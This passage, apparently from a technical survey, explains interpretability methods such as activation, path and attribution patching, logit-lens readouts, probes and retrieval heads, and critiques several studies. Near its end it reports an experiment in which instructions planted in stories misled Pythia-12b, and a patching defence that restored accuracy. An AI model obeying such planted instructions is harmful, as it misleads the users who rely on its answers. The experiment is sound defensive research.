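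| Last position, after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last position, after layer 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last position, after layer 8 or any later layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, only the position of the city's name holds information that distinguishes the two prompts. Once a head has copied the name to the last position, restoring the original position no longer helps. The rows for layer 5 show how much of the copying each model has done by then. The 1s for later layers in the bottom row show only that the information has arrived, and they would be the same if layers 9 to 12 did nothing. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects at the last position in late layers, and called them unsurprising.

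An experimenter who patches at only one position can miss an effect that appears at another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyming couplets in Qwen3 models, using pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "grief" and "pain". Patching at that last word had a clear effect in models with at least 4 billion parameters, and the peak score rose from 0.48 at that size to 0.74 at 32 billion. Patching at the line break just after the word had no effect distinguishable from noise at any model size. The study used only five pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain.

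### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component. If the answer changes, the head may have written to the output directly, or a later head may have read what it wrote and acted on it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. It tests the connection between a sender, such as an attention head, and a receiver, such as the final residual-stream vector or another head's query. It takes four runs:

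1. Run the model on the altered prompt and cache its activations.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and cache its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, holding every other head at its original value. Record what the receiver would get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only what the receiver gets to the recorded value, and measure the output.

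The other heads stay fixed in the third run, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. In the fourth run, everything after the receiver responds normally.

Wang and colleagues began with the output as the receiver, and made the altered prompts by replacing all the names with random ones. They patched activations from the altered prompts into the original ones, which is noising. Before patching, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56. Only a few heads in the last layers changed it much when patched, namely the three name movers and the two heads that lower the correct name's score.

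They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. They continued backwards in this way, added other tests, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The experimenter names the paths that supposedly matter, feeds all the others from a different prompt, and measures how much the model's loss changes:

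proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the other paths altered) / (average change in a baseline)

The changes are absolute values, so an increase on one prompt cannot cancel a decrease on another. In the main experiment, the baseline altered every path through the two heads under study.

Those were induction heads, which perform the lookup task that Sanford and colleagues studied. In the simplest account, they rely on the two-layer solution already described, in which a single first-layer head supplies the record of previous tokens. This account left out connections that carried much of the effect. In a two-layer model trained on web text, its paths explained 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and dropping some paths that seemed unnecessary, raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.

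### What the prompt pair traces

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation traces information about the language. Components that detect that the sentence is about a location behave the same way on all three prompts, so neither pair would reveal them, even if the answer depended on them.

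Researchers can use several prompt pairs to separate the parts of one task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied letter counting with prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". It changed the word to "ada" in one corrupted version, the letter to "p" in another, and both in a third.

The choice of words to replace also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", denoising detected only one of the three name movers. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the two earlier names with random ones, it detected all three, but none of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This makes sense because the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so redirecting attention cannot restore the name, while a name mover's cached output already contains it.

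Wang and colleagues used the same principle to find out what those directing heads pass on. They suspected two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. They built sentences that preserved, inverted or randomised the first signal and preserved or inverted the second, then patched the heads' outputs from each kind of sentence into the original run. A simple formula predicted the resulting logit difference with an average error of 7 per cent of its original value:

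logit difference ≈ 2.31 · *position* + 0.99 · *name*

Here *position* is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and *name* is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. The position signal therefore had more than twice the effect of the name signal. A single pair that inverted both signals would have shown only their combined effect.

In the France prompt, an experimenter can replace "London" with "Rome" to trace the city name given in the context. To trace the stored answer, the experimenter could change both mentions of "France" to "Spain" and measure Paris minus Madrid. Neither pair is suited to finding the components that determine whether the model uses the context or stored knowledge, because the model may use the same source for both prompts in a pair, and those components could then have the same activations in both runs.

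Tracing the choice requires a pair of runs with the same facts but different choices. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does this with models that take images as well as text. Each pair uses the same picture of an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt calls for the colour in the picture, and the other calls for the object's usual colour. The study patches heads and MLPs at the last position in both directions and counts how often the top answer flips. For example, a flip rate of 0.33 for a component patched from the "picture" run means that its activation changed the answer from the usual colour to the pictured one in a third of the examples.

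## Locating context use without running every intervention

Exact patching requires one run per activation, which is too slow for realistic documents. For a 10,000-token contract, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has more than ten million head and MLP outputs to patch. Researchers therefore look for methods that need far fewer runs. Some read information from the activations without changing them, and others use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

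### Carrying an output measure into the network

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, designed ARC-JSD to find the sentence behind a response and then the heads and MLPs whose outputs depend on that sentence. The first stage is leave-one-out with a different score, the sum of the Jensen–Shannon divergences at all the response tokens:

score of sentence *i* = Σ over response tokens *j* of JSD( *P*(token *j* | full context), *P*(token *j* | context without *i*) )

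The sentence with the highest score counts as the source. Li and colleagues tested this method on four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using three question-answering benchmarks whose contexts averaged about 5, 51 and 94 sentences. They counted an attribution as correct if the top-scoring sentence was the one the benchmark marked as evidence. Accuracy was about 10.7 per cent higher on average than with rival methods, including ContextCite.

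Those marks show which sentence supports the answer, so the accuracy figure tests a contributive method against corroborative labels.

The scores can also show when an answer depends on two sentences. One question asked where the grocery company that owns Tom Thumb is based. One passage named the company (score 6.14) and another gave its city (6.73).

The next stage applies the same divergence inside the network. Li and colleagues run the model with the full context and again without the top sentence, and record the output of every head and MLP in both runs. They turn each output into a distribution over the vocabulary with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to an intermediate vector:

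*P_c* = softmax( *W_U* · norm(output of component *c*) )

Here *W_U* is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector. A component's score is the divergence between its two distributions, summed over the response tokens. Two runs are therefore enough to score every component.

On most benchmarks, the highest-scoring heads were in the higher layers, which partly agrees with earlier work on heads that copy text from the context. High-scoring MLPs were in the middle and higher layers.

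In one of several checks, Li and colleagues compared the ranking with a second one, based on how far each layer's attention or MLP moved the readout towards the response. Their table reports Spearman correlations from 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so these values do not show how well the rankings agree. The procedure also compares each ranking with a combined list built partly from that ranking, which favours agreement.

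The other checks were interventions. Masking the ten highest-scoring heads changed the response distribution by an average JSD of 2.23 (spread 0.12), while masking ten random heads changed it by 1.53 (spread 0.76). The difference between the averages is smaller than the spread for random heads, so masking some random sets probably changed the response about as much as masking the chosen heads. Masking can also change a response by disrupting grammar or fluency, so a large change does not show that the heads were using the context.

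In another test, on 200 HotpotQA questions, they scaled down five high-scoring heads and MLPs in Qwen2-7B whenever these moved the readout away from the response. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the correct answer even though the attributed context contained the correct one. The hallucination rate fell from 13.4 to 8.2 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent when they scaled down random components. A measure of factual accuracy stayed at about 76 with the chosen components and fell to 69.4 with the random ones. This is better evidence that the components matter, although the difference in hallucinations is only about ten answers, and they did not use a component's JSD score to decide when to scale it down.

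Finally, they switched off each head and MLP layer of Qwen2-1.5B, one at a time, on TyDi QA. Switching off components with higher scores tended to cause larger drops in attribution accuracy. This is the most direct check of the ranking, but it covers only one small model and the benchmark with the shortest contexts.

### Why a changed readout need not change the answer

A high ARC-JSD score means that a component's output, read on its own, favours different tokens when the sentence is missing. The component may still have little influence on the answer.

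One reason is that the rescaling discards the size of the output. Suppose we add a head to layer 10 of toy model 2 that writes 0.001 · *u(x)*, a thousandth of what the layer-8 head writes. After rescaling, the two heads' outputs are identical, so their readouts and ARC-JSD scores are too. But switching off the layer-8 head would lower the London-minus-Paris logit difference by 5, while switching off the new head would lower it by 0.005.

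Later components can also erase much of a large output before the last layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studied this in a four-layer model, where later components removed about 90 per cent of one head's output, according to the summary in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026). To isolate the erasure, the study compared the later components' outputs in a normal run with their outputs when that head's contribution was missing.

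A component may also affect the output through later components, and the logit lens doesn't measure that effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads mainly change where the name mover heads attend. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that projecting such a component's output directly onto the vocabulary shows only a side effect. It argues for first multiplying the output by the matrices of the later components through which it acts.

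The late layers would probably rank highly even if they did not use the context. Once a head has copied "London" to the last position, every later component at that position receives a different input when the sentence is missing, so its output may change. The logit lens also works best on late layers, where vectors are closest to the final-layer vectors that the unembedding matrix was trained on. An early head that copied the fact from the context could therefore score lower than a late head that only received it.

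Logit-lens results sometimes agree with interventions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its logit-lens analysis with path patching and found that the results differed mainly in magnitude. The path patching measured components' direct effects on the output, which the lens is meant to estimate, so it confirmed those estimates but did not measure total effects. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) addressed this in the language model Chinchilla by using direct contributions to choose 45 components and then patching each one.

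### Positions that a probe can read

A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can find information that the logit lens misses, but it can also find information that the model does not use.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, compared probes with patching on prompts that each gave five worked examples of a task, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new word. The eight tasks included putting a word in capitals, repeating it and giving its opposite. The examples count as context here because the model has to work out the task from them.

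In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe at the last token of the final example identified the task correctly every time from layer 4 onwards. Cheng and Zhang replaced the vector at that token with its average from ten prompts for a different task. This did not make the model perform the other task at any of the 28 layers. Overwriting the vector in layer 14 with zeros or random numbers left accuracy at 100 per cent, so the model could perform the task without it.

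The token itself may explain much of the probe's success. The last token of an example is part of an answer, and a digit or a word in capitals is enough to identify the kind of task. Even at layer 0, the probe was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

Patching several positions together had a much larger effect. For one pair of tasks, replacing the answer tokens of all five examples at layer 8 made the model put words in capitals, rather than repeat them, in 94 per cent of cases. Replacing the examples' input words had no effect. The effect was strongest at layer 8 and fell to 30 per cent by layer 12, even when the patch replaced the examples in full.

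Layer 8 is not a general location for task information, however. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the average success rate was 16.7 per cent, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. Capitals with a full stop and capitals without one did not transfer to each other. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the transfer carries a template for the form of the output, which would explain why it worked between similar formats but not between different ones.

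For three pairs that transferred well, they also varied how many answer tokens they replaced. Replacing ten of about 19 tokens succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and replacing all of them 90 per cent. They take this to mean that every position contributes necessary information. A simpler explanation is that the tokens they left alone still specified the original task, and the model followed those. This would also explain why destroying a single position had no effect.

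Cheng and Zhang tried patching the last example token, the separator and the first token of the query, but they report no test of the prompt's last token, where the answer begins. Their experiment therefore does not rule out all patches at a single position.

### Vectors that change the answer but do not spell it out

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed such vectors by averaging the activations at the last position over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can have much the same effect as giving the examples.

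Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The lens counted as successful if, at some layer, it ranked the right token among the top ten in more than 10 per cent of cases, and steering if it produced the right answer in more than 10 per cent of cases. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 task-model pairs, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

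The capital-city task in the base Llama-3.1-8B shows one of the largest gaps. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0 per cent accuracy, while the logit lens reached at most 5.6 per cent. That maximum came at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens is the same as the model's own output, so the low figure there cannot be due to an answer encoded in a form that the output map cannot decode.

Part of the gap must therefore come from the comparison itself. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the added vector. The scoring rules also differed. The lens succeeded only if it found the answer's first token immediately, while steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens. Nadaf repeated the lens test on steered runs and still found at most 7.8 per cent for this task. Since those runs usually produced the right capital, the scoring rules probably explain much of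 the gap.

Decoding the vectors directly gives clearer evidence. Nadaf multiplied them by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Even for tasks such as forming plurals, where steering was more than 90 per cent accurate, most of these tokens were meaningless fragments. On average, at most 3.5 per cent of them were correct outputs for any input of the task. The same vector is used for every input, so it can't favour one input's answer, but if it worked by directly raising the scores of answers, it should at least favour words of the right kind. The vectors probably work by changing what later layers compute, so a logit-lens ranking would miss them.

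The effect of steering on later readouts varied between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. In Llama and Gemma, successful steering often left the readouts almost unchanged.

Nadaf also tried stronger methods of decoding the answer. A version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer closed only one of 14 gaps. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where the logit lens had failed.

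The probes needed a control because a probe can score well without using the activations. On the colour task, they put the right colour among their top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colours that a probe can do well by guessing the most frequent ones.

### Attribution patching

Readouts have these problems because they do not measure effects on the output. Attribution patching estimates those effects for every component at once. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* (2023) as a fast approximation to activation patching.

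Let *a* be a component's activation in the corrupted run, *a′* its activation in the clean run, and *Y(a)* the output measure when the component has the value *a* and everything after it recomputes. Exact patching measures *Y(a′)* − *Y(a)*. For a small change in the activation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

*Y(a′)* − *Y(a)* ≈ (*a′* − *a*) · ∇*Y(a)*

The gradient ∇*Y(a)* gives the rate at which *Y* changes with each entry of the activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass. The procedure requires a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass through the corrupted run. Each estimate is then a multiplication and a sum.

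Nanda compares the computation that exact patching and attribution patching need in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, exact patching of every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda recommends it for finding candidates, which exact patching can then check.

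In the toy models, the estimates are exact for the logit difference but not for probabilities. If London and Paris are the only possible answers, a difference of *d* logits gives London the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is not linear in *d*. This curve is still fairly flat at *d* = −2, the corrupted score. The first-order estimate extends that slope in a straight line, so it underestimates the effect of the patch.

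| Rise in London's probability | Layer-2 head in model 3 (+2.5 logits) | Layer-2 head in model 1 (+5 logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| First-order estimate | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Second-order estimate, one step | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| Second-order estimate, five steps | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The second-order rows add a curvature term. This helps with the smaller patch, but with the larger one it predicts that London's probability will rise by more than 1, which is impossible. Dividing the patch into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each step removes most of that error.

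Attention can produce much larger errors. Suppose that in the corrupted run a head gives the sentence about France an attention weight of 0.001, and that a patch raises the sentence's attention score by 10. The weight rises to about 0.96, but the first-order estimate is only 0.011, because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small weight *α* becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/*α*), which is 6.9 here. Attribution patching could therefore miss a component that makes a head start attending to the context.

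One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from *a* to *a′*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates the need for it with the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Going from 0 to 1 changes the function by 0.993, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. Averaging over the path recovers the full change but requires a separate gradient for each point on the path.

Nanda found that attribution patching approximates exact patching decently for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, but badly for whole residual-stream vectors. Its accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one, π₀.₅, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For instructions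 with an altered direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change, but the exact effect was negative.

A fast method can have a low correlation with exact patching across all components and still locate context use well, if it is accurate on the few components with large effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested another fast method on 1,024 heads and found a rank correlation of 0.39 with exact patching. About 900 of those heads had a negligible effect, so their order was mostly noise.

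### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured exactly those errors. For each prompt, they took the five components with the largest exact effects and divided the average error on them by the range of the exact effects. They then corrected the estimates with the next term of the Taylor expansion. With *δ* = *a′* − *a*, the corrected estimate is

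*δ* · ∇*Y(a)* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *Y* with respect to the activation. This matrix would be very large, but backpropagating a second time gives the product *Hδ* without it. The table shows some of the results, as errors in per cent.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John-and-Mary sentences | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
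| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary sentences | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary sentences | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The one-step correction doubled the error for Pythia-410M because the patches were too big for a single step, as in the toy example. Using five steps reduced the error to below its original level.

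The corrected estimates come close to exact patching in the John-and-Mary sentences, where the model copies a name from the prompt. In factual recall, where the answer comes from the weights, the errors remain around half the range of the true effects even after correction. This difference matters for locating context use, but the source of the answer may not be its only cause. The tasks also used different corruptions, a swapped name in one and a random token in the other.

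Zhang and Wang also explain why earlier corrections were not enough. Those corrections relied on the curvature at the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, but most of the error arises in later layers as they process the changed activation. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

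A single bad estimate can leave a component out of a circuit. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang propose flagging such cases with a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. This head scored 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64 per cent of the components it flagged were false alarms.

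The reported count is two backward passes for each head and prompt with the one-step correction, and ten with the five-step version. An exact patch of the same head takes one forward run, which is less computation than either. The correction is useful for studying where the approximation fails, but for checking a short list of candidate heads, exact patching is faster and has no approximation error.

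In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduce computation by patching only some components exactly. On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors tend to have the same sign for many components. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. They use the remaining computation to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

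A test of this method on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 in each layer, used 256 exact patches per layer. The average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

Errors in the estimates also recur from one prompt to the next, so measurements on earlier prompts can be used to correct the estimate of a component's average effect on later ones. This correction reduced the error in the averages by 75 to 79 per cent for factual recall in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52 per cent for the John-and-Mary sentences in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had measured mainly components with large estimates, whose errors may not have been typical. Anyone using the method on a new task should therefore set aside some exact measurements to test whether the correction helps.

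### Learning which components to keep

All of these estimates are for changing one component at a time. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, even a perfect approximation to noising would therefore give an effect of zero for each head. *Matryoshka Attribution*, from September 2026, changes many components together.

In this method, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score *s* that starts at zero. Each training step picks a random number *k* and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*:

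*α* = sigmoid(*s* + *c*), with the constant *c* chosen so that Σ*α* = *k*

Every component then passes on a mixture of its own activation and its activation from another prompt:

*α* · (own activation) + (1 − *α*) · (activation from the other prompt)

The method measures how well the model still gives its original answer and adjusts all the scores by gradient descent. Because *k* varies, the scores come to rank the components, so that the best 20 include the best ten. The gradient in the first step has the same form as attribution patching, an activation difference times a gradient, but the method recomputes it in later steps with many components already altered.

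Arora and colleagues evaluated the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task, including the John-and-Mary sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of all other components with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. It averages this share over circuits of different sizes. *Matryoshka Attribution* scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

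A circuit that exactly reproduced the model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components produce a much larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does, probably because the ranking leaves out components that lower the right answer's score, like the two that Wang and colleagues included in their circuit. A method can therefore score highly on the benchmark by finding components that promote an answer, without describing everything the model does to reach it.

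Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and they add a second measure that counts how often the kept components still favor the original answer, giving more weight to small circuits. On this second measure, their method beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

*Matryoshka Attribution* also compares how different methods rank whole attention heads and MLP layers. The weaker gradient methods agreed with the paper's own method much more closely on the heads than on the MLPs. Exact patching of single components gave rankings similar to those of the paper's method. In a standard transformer, only attention heads can move a fact from the context to the last position, so a fast gradient estimate may be good enough to find candidates for that step. Its ranking of the MLPs needs more checking.

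## What interventions have found about where context is used

An experiment by Variengien and Winsor gives the broadest support for the view that interventions can find where a model uses its context. To answer a question about a document, a model has to bring two things to the last position: what the question asks for, which they call the request, and the item in the document that answers it. They tested whether these arrive at different layers.

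### Request patching

The test needed prompts whose parts could be recombined, so Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a set of 15 tasks that range from questions about short stories to translation and code. Within a task, every question makes sense with every context, and different questions about the same context have different one-token answers. For example, one prompt contains a story about a vet named Christopher in Valencia and a question about the city, while another contains a different story and a question about the main character's name.

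The researchers ran the model on a source prompt and copied the residual-stream vector at the last position, after a given layer, into the run on a target prompt. Later layers could still attend to the target's story and question at earlier positions. The model's answer showed how much of the computation the source run had completed by that layer. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers.

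| What the patched model answers | What the copied vector held | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The target's question about the target's story | Neither the request nor the answer | Before 13 |
| The source's question about the target's story | The request, but not the answer | 15–16 |
| The source's question about the source's story | The answer | 27 and later |

The middle row shows what Variengien and Winsor call request patching. Neither prompt would produce that answer by itself, but the patched model gave it as accurately as it answered ordinary prompts. So the request has reached the last position by layer 15, and the model retrieves the answer between layers 15 and 27.

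Accuracy on the mixed answer jumped from chance to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think that earlier layers work out the request at the question's tokens and that attention then carries the result to the last position, so they do not conclude that a single layer interprets the question. If they are right, the patch shows where in the layers the request reaches the last position, not where the model works it out.

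They repeated the experiment on 18 models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 70B, using 100 random pairs of prompts for each task. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model normally answered more than 70 per cent of prompts correctly. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer made the model give the mixed answer at least 70 per cent of the probability it normally gave to correct answers. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied vector seems to encode what the question means and not just its wording or position.

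Two of the task types limit what the result shows about context. In the factual-recall tasks, such as naming a country's continent, the answer is not in the prompt. Request patching still worked, and the model applied the source's question to the target's country. Models therefore read the request first and fetch the answer later for stored facts as well as for context. In the other task, models completed patterns in random strings, and the patch mostly failed in the larger models. Variengien and Winsor suspect that both steps are so simple in this task that several groups of heads carry them out in overlapping layers, so no layer would hold the request without part of the answer.

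The layers involved varied much less from prompt to prompt than the components within them. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers used path patching to list the heads and MLPs that supplied more than 3 per cent of the direct effect on the answer. On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of these components. When the researchers repeated the measurement on one prompt with different corrupted prompts, the overlap was 83 per cent, so noise in the method explains little of the variation. Some heads each fetched only one particular city, such as Cusco or Valencia.

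A patched run combines parts of two prompts, so the model might have solved the task in an unnatural way. To check this, Variengien and Winsor wrote ordinary prompts that combined the source prompt's question with the target prompt's story. Attention heads attended to the answer about 7 per cent less in the patched runs than in the ordinary ones, and their direct effects were about 11 per cent smaller. The model therefore seems to retrieve the answer in nearly its usual way when patched.

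Variengien and Winsor also transplanted only the attention patterns from the ordinary prompts, so that every head attended to the right part of the story. This gave the right answer a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the request patch, so attending to the right word was not enough. The difference came mainly from the late MLPs, which contributed less than in ordinary runs. They speculate that these MLPs could still detect the original question and worked against an answer that did not fit it.

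If the model represents the request separately, overwriting that representation should also undo instructions planted in a document. The researchers inserted such instructions into the stories, which made Pythia-12b name the wrong city and lowered its accuracy to 15.5 per cent. They then patched in the last-position vector from one trusted prompt that asked for the city in a different story, and accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. They could use the same trusted prompt throughout because every question asked for a city.

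### The choice between context and stored knowledge

The stories in ORION are invented, so the model has no stored answer that conflicts with them. Minder and colleagues introduced such a conflict with prompts that each contain a passage with a false statement, a question that the model can answer from memory, and an instruction to follow the context or ignore it. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 of these prompts, it answered correctly under both instructions about 90 per cent of the time.

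They then traced each of the three operations with its own prompt pairs.

| Operation traced | What differs between the two prompts | What stays the same | Layers found (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | Passage and question | 12–16 |
| Fetching the stored answer | A question about France or about Italy | Passage and "Ignore the context" | 13–18 and 24 |
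| Fetching the context's answer | A passage that says London or Rome | Question and "Only listen to the context" | From 24 |

The experimenters patched the combined attention output of whole layers at the last token. Because 32 layers give more than four billion possible sets, they built one set for each operation in two stages. In the first stage, they looked for an unbroken block of layers that, when patched, made the source prompt's answer readable at some point in the network with a probability of at least 0.85. They read intermediate vectors with a patchscope, a technique that uses the model itself to turn a vector into a distribution over tokens.

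Later layers can suppress the answer again, so the second stage moves up through the network and adds layers where the readable probability changes by more than 0.05. It stops once the source's answer leads the target's answer by 0.3 in the final output.

Patching layers 12 to 16 switched the model from the stored answer to the context's answer, or the reverse. These layers more likely carried a signal about which source to use than the answer itself, because when the patch switched the model to the context, the context's answer, "London", remained improbable in the readout until after layer 24. Further tests supported a separate role for layer 24. Without it, a new answer from the context never became the most probable at any layer, and a new stored answer appeared but then lost most of its probability. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 brings in whichever answer the signal indicates.

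The search covers only attention outputs at the last token, because attention is how information from the context gets there. It therefore cannot detect contributions from MLPs or from computation at other tokens. The instruction comes before the question in these prompts, so the question's tokens may already carry information from it before the last token does. The search also returns one set of layers that is enough to change the answer, without checking whether a different set would work as well.

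A choice between two sources needs only one bit of information, so Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries it. They took the residual-stream vector at the last token after layer 16 and replaced only its component along a unit vector *u*:

patched vector = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u* + (*u* · *h′*) *u*

Here *h* comes from the target prompt and *h′* from a source prompt with the opposite instruction. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained *u* so that this swap produced the source's answer. Then they removed the instruction from the prompts and set the component by hand, to 6 to make the model answer from the context and to −6 to make it answer from stored knowledge.

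When only this direction was changed, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer at both settings for 83 per cent of the prompts, compared with 95 per cent with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on the task. That model scored 73 per cent, far better than with written instructions. In the base model, the direction worked well if the prompt included ten worked examples and not at all without them.

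Because the researchers trained *u* to change the output, it might have been a direction that the model does not normally use, so they measured the component along *u* in ordinary runs with written instructions. Across versions of the model, the further apart the two instructions were along this direction, the better the model did the task, with a correlation of 0.908. This is evidence that the models use the direction, though the comparison covers only a few closely related versions. The same procedure found an effective direction in Gemma-2 9B and in Mistral 7B.

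Minder and colleagues report that both the fine-tuning and the direction worked better when the model could copy its answer straight from the passage than when the passage supplied only one step of a calculation.

### Heads that copy from the context

Other researchers have looked for the individual heads that do the copying. Their usual test hides a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks the model to repeat part of it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, restate the scoring rule that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. A head scores 1 at a generation step if the token to which it gives the most attention meets two conditions, and 0 otherwise:

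1. The token is part of the needle.
2. It is the same token that the model generates at that step.

The original version divides the total by the needle's length, so a head's score on one text is roughly the fraction of the needle it copied. Heads with high average scores are called retrieval heads.

A high score shows where a head attends while the model copies, but not whether the model needs that head. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested this by masking heads, that is, setting their outputs to zero. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters placed in up to 4,096 tokens of text from old books. Bayram used a simpler score, which measures how often the head's most-attended token is in the needle at the position where the answer begins. Any head that scored above 0.1 counted as a retrieval head.

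| Model | Heads masked | Accuracy before | Retrieval heads masked | Random other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In OLMo-2, a twelfth of the heads are necessary for the task, while removing as many others does not reduce accuracy. Bayram notes that the result is all-or-nothing partly because of the scoring, which counts the whole passphrase as wrong if one character is wrong. In Qwen2.5, more than half of the answers were still correct, so other heads must have been able to do the copying.

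A narrower intervention showed where within the heads the dependence lies. Both models encode position by rotating pairs of entries in the query and key vectors, some pairs quickly and others slowly. In OLMo-2, Bayram set the 32 slowest of 128 entries to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads, and accuracy fell to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random entries in the same heads left it at 0.98. A milder version with 16 entries lowered accuracy to 0.885 and raised perplexity on ordinary text by only about 1 per cent. The same change in other heads from the same layers had no effect on accuracy.

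The result depended heavily on how many heads the intervention covered. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slowest entries in 30 per cent of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 0.045. Zeroing them in half of the heads lowered it by 0.585, and in all of the heads by 0.975. Testing only the smallest group would have suggested that these entries hardly matter.

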